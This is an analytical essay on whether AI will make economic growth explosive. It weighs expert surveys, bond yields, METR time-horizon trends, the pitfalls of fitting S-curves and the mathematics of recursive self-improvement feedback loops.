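- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer and finishes years of research in months or days, while robots can help in any home or factory.

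An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, even if firms don't yet use it widely. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. The other groups' views were similar. AI specialists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 62%, compared with 61% for economists, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters.

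The groups also agreed closely on growth, with a median forecast of 2.5% a year in each, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's full paper. That is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are typically 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term, but far from explosive. Economists said that firms would be slow to adopt AI, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and political conflict would hold growth back.

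Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5% in 2050 under the rapid scenario, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that outperform people at most work. Electricity and computers spread slowly, but people had to install them and redesign factories to use them, which these machines could do themselves. A forecast of 3.5% therefore seems to require lasting weak links, strict regulation or a large fall in the amount of work people do. The economists do expect such a fall, from about 62% of adults in the labour force to 55% by 2050.

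The economists are also much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than their median forecast suggests. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under that scenario is 1.0% to 7.0% a year, which leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%. Since they give rapid progress a 14% chance, the scenario adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of growth above 7%. The chance of such growth after slower initial AI progress would add to this. Most of the economists therefore consider growth above 7% very unlikely, and explosive growth even less likely.

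The Forecasting Research Institute found that differences between the AI scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variation in the long-run economic forecasts, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The economists' median growth forecast for 2050 is only one percentage point higher if AI progress is rapid, while their 80% range for that scenario is six points wide. People who agreed about what AI could do would therefore still disagree about its effect on growth, so better AI would not settle the dispute by itself.

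People's answers also depend on whether a survey asks about growth directly. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues instead asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 but people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Korinek and colleagues then ran their model on each person's answers for the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year in 2030, more than twice the 2.5% that the public in the earlier survey forecast directly.

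The later date and the exclusion of people who were unsure about some questions may explain part of the difference. But people who forecast growth directly probably start from its usual rate, whereas the model adds AI's effect to a 2% trend and leaves out recessions and shortages of demand. Direct forecasters may underestimate a change without precedent, and the model's growth rates may be too high because it makes too little allowance for common setbacks. A quarter of the respondents' answers imply growth of about 3% or less, and another quarter imply about 10% or more.

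The economists' forecasts look cautious by the same model. Their forecast of 3.3% growth for 2030 under rapid progress falls between the model's growth figures for the modest scenario, in which AI does 4% of all work, and the substantial one, in which it does 12%. So the economists seem to expect machines that can outperform people at most tasks to do only a small part of the work in 2030. That is possible, especially if the machines have only just become that capable, but it leaves a lot of room for faster growth later.

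### What investors' spending can reveal

Investors lose money if they are wrong about growth, so their decisions may be more informative than survey answers. In the GATE simulation, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that if it did all their work, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner would be very valuable. The largest commitments at the time, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, were around $500 billion.

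Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment was so much lower than the ideal figure. Allowing for uncertainty and for the research benefits that firms cannot capture reduces that figure only to about 15% of world output. Investors might also fear regulation or high taxes on their profits, or be slow to believe in something so unusual. Potlogea and Ho accept that investors may instead see an obstacle that GATE leaves out.

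Low investment is evidence that investors were not confident of full automation within a few years, but it is weak evidence about what they expected after that. A firm builds a data centre if it expects enough revenue before the chips become obsolete, whether it expects growth to level off ten years later or to keep accelerating.

### What interest rates can reveal

Long-term interest rates look further ahead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to make growth much faster. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A common textbook version of the argument is

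real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is the yearly return people would want for waiting even if their income never changed. The constant γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, steady growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of about 3%, and steady growth of 30% gives about 31%.

Fast growth also raises the demand for capital, because firms want to build more machines. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the yearly return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3% by 2030 for this reason alone. Their model does not yet include people's reluctance to save when they expect to be richer, which could raise the return much further.

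Interest rates should also rise if people expect AI to cause human extinction, because they would have less reason to save. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either much greater wealth or extinction.

The table applies the textbook equation to a 30-year bond, with impatience at 1% and γ at 1. In the explosive case, growth stays at 2% for 20 years and then jumps to 30% for the last ten.

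| What investors expect over the next 30 years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth throughout | 3.0% |
| A 10% chance of explosive growth, otherwise 2% | 3.3% |
| A 50% chance of explosive growth, otherwise 2% | 5.1% |
| Explosive growth for certain | 11.7% |
| 2% growth plus a one-off gain of 50% | 4.4% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate on a 30-year bond by less than 0.4 percentage points. Explosive growth would make investors so rich that the bond's payment would hardly matter to them, so they value the bond mainly for what it would pay if growth stays ordinary. The 10% chance therefore lowers the bond's price by at most 10%, and the effect on the interest rate is spread over 30 years.

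The limit is the same however explosive the growth. A 10% chance of a singularity would have almost the same effect on this bond as a 10% chance of steady 30% growth, so its interest rate would not show whether investors expect hyperbolic or exponential growth. The rate also would not distinguish explosive growth from a level effect, because a one-off gain of 50% that investors were sure of would raise it about as much as a 37% chance of explosive growth. Bonds with different maturities could help show when investors expect growth to rise, but they would still measure only what investors believe.

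In the January 2023 forum post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% a year. The yield had been below zero in 2021, but most of the increase came in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. By the textbook equation, a 2.5% yield is hard to reconcile with investors being confident of explosive growth within 30 years, but it is compatible with them giving it a one-in-ten chance.

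Low interest rates are also weaker evidence that investors don't expect rapid growth if faster growth does not always make people want to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the goods people already have, an extra dollar will be worth less to them in the future. But if it means treatments that add decades to a healthy life, people may want to save more now to pay for them, and interest rates could fall.

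Competition for wealth could push interest rates up instead. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and their wages go to whoever controls the AI systems. Households that are richer when the technology arrives control more of those systems. In the model, even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially before the technology exists. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors do not expect such AI soon, but a high rate would be harder to convert into a growth forecast because part of it could reflect competition for wealth.

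Changes in interest rates over a few days are easier to connect to AI than the overall level of rates, which also depends on government debt, inflation and central banks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, whereas greater confidence in explosive growth would be expected to raise them. In a standard model of asset prices, the fall means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. A release can also disappoint investors who had expected a better system, so yields may fall even when AI is improving quickly.

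## Can curve fitting separate the two in advance?

Fitting a hyperbola and an S-curve to the data so far rarely shows early on which one growth will follow. S-curves with very different ceilings look almost the same until they start to bend, and a hyperbola that starts from ordinary growth takes decades to stand out from the noise in GDP. AI capabilities grow fast enough for a quicker test, but the S-curves that researchers have fitted to AI data rest on very little evidence of a bend.

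### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Solving the logistic equation for output gives

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the curve is very nearly

Y(t) ≈ K e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt)

This is exponential growth. Early data determine r and the product K e^(−rt₀), but many pairs of K and t₀ give the same product, so a much higher ceiling with a later inflection point can produce almost the same early curve.

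The gap between the two curves, as a fraction of the exponential, is exactly Y/K, so a quantity that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential. Suppose two technologies both start at about 1 and roughly double every year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After three years they stand at 7.4 and 8.0, and after four years at 13.8 and 16.0. A measurement error of 10% would hide the difference for the first three years, and a slightly lower estimate of r would account for much of the difference that remained. Yet the first technology reaches its inflection point in less than seven years and the second in more than thirteen.

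*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg et al., 2021) shows that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. Growth data contain little information about damping, the part of the equation that eventually stops growth. Fits to early data also tend to mistakenly put the inflection point near the present, and therefore the ceiling near twice today's level, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it passes the inflection point. A few low readings at the end of a series can look like the start of a bend.

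### How long would a hyperbola stay hidden?

A hyperbola is hard to detect for a different reason. If growth starts at g₀, its average over the first T years is

average growth = −ln(1 − εg₀T) / (εT)

With g₀ = 2% and ε = 1, growth averages 2.23% a year over ten years. The standard deviation of annual US growth has been roughly 2 percentage points since the Second World War. If each year's deviation is independent, the standard error of a ten-year average is 2/√10, or about 0.63 points. The acceleration adds 0.23 points, about a third of the standard error. An economy with a constant 2% trend would average 2.23% or more in over a third of decades by chance.

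The table shows how long it takes for the extra growth to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

| Feedback exponent ε | Average growth over ten years | Years until detection | Growth rate by then | Year of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.05% | 72 | 3.1% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 43 | 3.5% | 100 |
| 1 | 2.23% | 26 | 4.2% | 50 |
| 2 | 2.55% | 15 | 5.0% | 25 |
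| 4 | 4.02% | 9 | 7.1% | 12.5 |

Stronger feedback shortens the wait but leaves less time afterwards. With ε = 4, detection comes three and a half years before the singularity.

These waits assume that economists know the starting trend exactly, which is optimistic. Even then, about half of such economies would still be below the threshold at the end of the wait, by chance. A test that gave more weight to later years, when the acceleration is larger, would shorten the wait for ε = 1 only from 26 years to 24. Less volatile data would help more, cutting the wait to 18 years if annual growth varied by 1 point instead of 2.

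Passing the test would show only that growth had risen above 2%. The economy described in the opening section, which gets a one-off 30% gain from AI, would pass it within a decade.

### Plotting growth against the size of the economy

A better test is to plot the growth rate against the level of output, rather than either against time. Exponential growth gives a flat line, and hyperbolic growth gives a rising one. Logistic growth gives a straight line that falls from the initial growth rate, r, to zero at the ceiling. The slowdown appears earlier in this plot than in a graph of the level over time, as it did for world population.

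The plot needs accurate data, because a growth rate is calculated from the difference between two measurements. If each year's level has an independent error of 1%, the growth rate has an error of about 1.4 percentage points. That would hide the trend in the growth rate of an economy growing at 2% a year, but it hardly matters for a technology that doubles every year.

A rising line is also weak evidence of where it will turn down. In the earlier example of damped hyperbolas, an economy that had doubled in size was growing at 3.2% with a tenfold ceiling and 3.9% with a 100-fold one. With annual noise of 2 percentage points, telling these rates apart would take more than 30 years of data at that size, but the economy would have doubled again well before then.

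The plot can also mislead when one technology follows another. For example, one technology might follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10, and a second might follow one with a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point 12 years later. Each starts out growing at 50% a year, and the plot shows their combined level. Growth falls from 46% when the level is 0.8 to 26% when it is 5.2. A straight line through those points reaches zero growth at a level of about 11, although the true ceiling is 110. Growth bottoms out at 13% when the level is near 10, then climbs back to 27% as the second technology takes over.

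Someone who saw only that recovery could make the opposite mistake and infer a hyperbola, even though the curve consists of two sigmoids. The growth rate doubles as the level rises from 10 to 37, as it would on a hyperbola with ε of about 0.55, which is also Roodman's estimate for world output.

Oil forecasters have used this kind of plot for decades, with cumulative production as the level. Sandberg and colleagues count "peak oil" among the failures of sigmoid forecasting. US crude production did peak in 1970 and then declined for decades, but a new technology, shale drilling, carried it past the old record in 2018.

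### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For each model, METR fits the curve

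chance of success = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^b)

where d is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that the same data support a plateau equally well. The paper fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Only three of these models came out after that date, so the evidence for an inflection was weak.

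The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as their size implies, that means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison favours the logistic curve, because it has an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a one-minute horizon and a two-hour one. Errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

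Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, capability is the product of a base model's ability and a gain from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. Each factor follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The error was 204 with sigmoid factors and 2,875 with exponential ones. The larger error should not count against exponential growth, because a plain exponential like METR's is a special case of the two-factor model and had an error of only 340. The errors differ because they fitted the two-factor models to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks rather than to their horizons.

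Ge and colleagues use a theorem to explain how several sigmoids can look exponential for a while. Suppose capability is the product of k sigmoids, each of which grows at the same rate before its inflection point. At first, capability grows at k times that rate. Each inflection removes one sigmoid's contribution, until growth stops after the last. In this model, growth can only slow unless a breakthrough adds a new sigmoid. They conclude that a forecast of continued exponential growth is a forecast of more breakthroughs.

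### What METR measured afterwards

On a logistic curve, a quantity can at most double after the inflection point. The simple curve therefore implied that no later model's horizon would be more than twice the level of June 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates as of October 2026, including these:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
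| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

The estimated horizon more than doubled in the three months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, all of it after the supposed inflection. The confidence intervals overlap, so this comparison alone would not refute the curve. METR's update of November 2026 is much stronger evidence against it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is eight times the estimate for Opus 4.5.

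The two-factor model is harder to judge because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, leaving only a few months to compare them. But so far horizons have grown faster than either curve projected, which counts against the model. With a seven-month doubling time, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours would have grown to about 12 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. The plateau could still come later, as it could on almost any sigmoid. Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and said that new data should decide between the curves.

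The shorter doubling time means that the growth rate has risen along with the level. A hyperbola would produce this pattern, but so would a new technology added to an old one, and reasoning is an obvious candidate for the new technology. Part of the change also comes from the measurements. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) reports that, for the same AI models, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

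In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. That bias would distort the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it.

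Human working time may be an uneven scale for measuring AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system that improved steadily would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down, and this bend in the curve would come only from the choice of units. Recent models are well past that range, so this unevenness cannot explain why their horizons are growing so quickly.

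Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall need a scale on which each unit is an equal gain in capability, as each degree is an equal gain in temperature, and no such scale exists. METR's horizon at least has a concrete meaning, since a rise from five hours to forty means a change in which tasks a model can finish, whatever it implies about the growth of "capability" in general.

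The tasks are another limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A computer can check the results of most of METR's tasks, and developers can also train models most easily on this kind of work. The update added some tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

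### Counting AI systems and papers

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They forecast that the third, based on deep learning, would fade around 2035–2040 unless a new theoretical breakthrough started another. Data on AI papers from the preprint server arXiv gave a midpoint in late 2024. They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that a technological singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

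Both series end in 2023, so both midpoints lie beyond the data. Jin and colleagues also expected the number of notable systems to roughly double between 2023 and 2040. A logistic fit tends to produce this pattern, with an inflection point close to the present and a ceiling about twice today's level, when the data contain no bend.

The paper's estimates show that the data only loosely constrain the ceiling. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two. Together, these curves fit the past almost perfectly, as does the curve for the total, and both approaches give about 770 systems for 2023. But the ceilings of the separate curves add up to about 1,250, while the ceiling for the total is about 1,740, nearly 40% higher. The separate curves also have their latest midpoints in 2017, 2021 and 2022, all earlier than the midpoint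 of the total.

These counts also measure activity rather than ability. GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra each add one to the list, although Astra can do far more. The yearly number of notable systems could peak in 2024 even if the systems were improving faster than ever.

Measures of ability do show faster progress since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a composite index of test scores for Anthropic's models. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The index covers only one developer, but its faster growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI progress was fastest around 2024.

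### Tests that stop at 100%

Many AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. These scores must level off because no model can score above 100%. The resulting S-curve's ceiling comes from the test and is not evidence of a ceiling on AI.

METR's formula shows how this happens. Suppose a test consists entirely of tasks that take people eight hours, and set b to 1 for simplicity. A model with a one-hour horizon completes 11% of them. As the horizon doubles repeatedly to 64 hours, the score rises to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The gains grow from 9 percentage points to 17 and then shrink back to 9. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the score follows an exact logistic curve over time, even though the horizon's growth never slows.

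If the horizon grew hyperbolically, its measured value would also level off at the test's maximum, only sooner. Researchers usually respond to a saturated benchmark by writing a harder one, which then produces its own S-curve. The dates at which successive tests saturate can therefore be more informative than the shape of any single curve.

The time horizon has no maximum, which is one reason METR adopted it, but measuring it accurately requires tasks long enough that models often fail them. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has very few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, is so wide that models with very different abilities could have the same estimate. Adding longer tasks helps until models can complete those too.

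### From AI capability to economic output

Even a perfect capability curve would not reveal the shape of economic growth. Take tasks that earn a third of national income, let AI multiply productivity in them by A, and leave everything else unchanged. With σ = 0.5, the weak-link formula gives

Y = 1 / (2/3 + 1/(3A))

If A doubles every year, output rises to 1.20 times its starting level after one year, 1.33 times after two and 1.41 times after three, and it never exceeds 1.5 times. Writing A as e^(rt) turns the formula into

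Y = 1.5 / (1 + 0.5e^(−rt))

which is exactly a logistic curve. Exponential progress in AI has produced an S-curve in output, and hyperbolic progress would only bring output to the same ceiling sooner.

Conversely, output can grow hyperbolically even when AI capability follows an S-curve. Suppose AI systems stop improving once they can do every job in production and research as well as a person, but firms keep building more of them. In the model of automated production and research described earlier, the growing number of systems is enough to make output grow hyperbolically.

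Growth therefore depends on how much work AI takes over, and benchmarks are an uncertain guide to that. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that actual research tasks are much messier than test tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company cannot establish a long-run trend, but they show that AI can improve quickly on benchmarks while improving more slowly at the work that matters for growth.

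## Is the AI research feedback loop strong and fast enough?

Whether AI research could make growth hyperbolic depends on how strong and fast its feedback loop is. The loop's strength is the size of each improvement relative to the one that led to it, and it must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The loop's speed depends on the generation time, which is the length of one cycle, such as the time from one AI model to the successor it helps build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring both, along with how well improvements carry over into successor systems.

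### Estimating how quickly ideas get harder to find

The strength depends heavily on β, which measures diminishing returns to research. In the equation introduced earlier, technology A grows at a rate proportional to research effort divided by A^β. If that rate has been constant for a long time, research effort and A^β must have grown equally fast. Research effort must therefore have grown β times as fast as technology, which gives

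β = growth rate of research effort / growth rate of technology

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this approach in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Keeping that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so effort grew about 6.7% a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2. The β of 3.1 for the whole US economy comes from the same paper.

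AI researchers usually quote the reciprocal of β, which they call r, or the return to research. It is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. The figures above give an r of about 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy. If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1. With an r of 1.4, for example, doubling cumulative research makes software 2.6 times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.6 times as much research.

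*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for five kinds of software. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints. The table combines the paper's intervals with the central estimates that the research organisation Forethought later quoted.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval for r | Same interval expressed as β |
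|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | – |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 0.5–3.7 | 0.3–2.2 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 0.3–4.1 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. Software ideas therefore seem to get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in the economy as a whole, but probably faster than ideas for better chips. It is still unclear whether they get harder slowly enough for software to accelerate by itself.

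### Why the software estimates are weak

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions behind such estimates are less reliable than most people realise. Researchers often measure effort by counting papers in one field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Counting a company's staff and computing power instead misses the academic research that the company uses. Either method can bias r upwards or downwards, depending on whether the effort it misses grew faster or slower than the effort it counts.

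It is also hard to tell how much additional researchers can speed up progress, because rapid progress itself attracts researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not correct for this in their chess data. They also found that dividing one growth rate by the other, as in the formula above, probably overestimates the return to chess research substantially.

Past researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments, whereas a growing AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would have less per researcher. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a common formula for combining research labour with computing power, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The weak-link formula gives almost the same limit, 32-fold, if labour and computing power each account for half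 of research and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83.

A 30-fold speed-up would still produce decades of progress in a year, but the pace would level off at that multiple, and it would fall again if ideas kept getting harder to find. An elasticity of 1 or more would remove the cap. Better researchers might also partly make up for a shortage of computing power by designing experiments more carefully. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

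An AI company could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling researchers alone barely sped up progress, but doubling both sped it up a lot, computing power would be the bottleneck.

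### The chance that each loop accelerates

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for Forethought, uses evidence of this kind to estimate rough probabilities. It assumes that AI already does all the work of improving AI, and it leaves out regulation and any other human decision to slow down.

| Feedback loop | Estimate of r | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
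|---|---|---|
| AI improves the software it runs on | About 1.2, range 0.4–3.6 | 50% |
| AI designs better chips | About 4 | 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | Above 1 | 80% |

The estimate for chip design starts from an r of 5 for all hardware research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reduce this to 3 because human thinking may account for only 60% of the inputs. They then double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models to be trained. Finally, they lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. From 4, r could fall by almost three-quarters without stopping the acceleration. The 65% is modest because they have doubts about the estimate and because experts warn that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

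A feedback loop in chip production requires less optimistic assumptions. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1, although scarcer raw materials would lower it.

Several loops can sustain acceleration together even if none could alone, because their r values add. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of sustained acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would already be 83% for the pair and 97% for all three. Their estimates are lower, which is consistent with their view that the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence helped little with research.

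These probabilities don't indicate when AI will take over the research. In a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Any acceleration would eventually end, because r falls as a technology approaches its physical limits.

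### Acceleration without a singularity

In the hyperbolic equation, any feedback exponent above zero leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this depends on the assumption that growth follows a power of the level already reached. In general, suppose that capability A improves by f(A) a year. A small improvement dA then takes dA/f(A) years, and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

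t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's level to infinity

If the total is finite, capability reaches infinity at that date; otherwise there is no singularity, however fast growth becomes. f(A) must also stay above zero, or progress would stop along the way.

The table compares three possibilities. Capability starts at 2 in each case, and the first doubling takes one year.

| Yearly improvement is proportional to | Tenth doubling takes | First 100 doublings take | Singularity |
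|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 100 years | Never |
| A log A | 50 days | 6.7 years | Never |
| A² | 17 hours | Just under 2 years | After 2 years |

When improvement is proportional to A log A, each doubling is faster than the last, so growth is super-exponential. But the nth doubling takes roughly a fixed interval divided by n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A million doublings would take only about 20 years, but capability would still be finite. If improvement is proportional to A(log A)² instead, doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n². Their sum is finite, so capability becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity.

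Ord describes how A log A could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows because researchers learn from one another. If that benefit grows with the logarithm of their number, their combined output is proportional to A log A. The exact form matters less than how hard it is to detect. In this example, a 1% rise in capability makes yearly improvement 1.14% larger when A is 1,000 and 1.07% larger when A is a million. Someone who measured only those responses would find the loop strong enough for progress to accelerate, and could easily mistake it for one that leads to a singularity.

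The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them can rise to infinity at a finite date, but this means only that the system has become 100% reliable. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would show that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR uses, not that it could learn new skills efficiently or invent something important.

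### Why generation time matters more than doubling time

The integral treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to build a better AI system before that system can help with the next one. Suppose each system takes six months to build and raises capability, A, by A². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, after two and a half years. At the same yearly pace, the continuous equation would reach infinity after six months. If each system takes a fixed time to build, only a finite number can appear before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible.

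In the last of those steps, capability rises 1,807-fold in six months, doubling about every 17 days. The doubling time has fallen steeply even though the generation time hasn't changed. It can keep falling towards zero without a singularity, as long as each new system brings a larger improvement than the one before.

A singularity requires the generation time itself to shrink. Ord uses an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research that makes this possible. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they achieve the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

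2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. Improvements of the same size are therefore enough if the generations shorten fast enough. Even enormous improvements are not enough if the nth generation takes 1/n years, because those times add up to infinity.

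If a generation can't take less than three months, growth in Solomonoff's example eventually becomes exponential. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but every later one takes three months, so computing speed then grows 16-fold a year. Ten years after the start, it would be about 500 million times its original level.

Ord expects such a minimum partly because the fastest loops improve only a small part of an AI system. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

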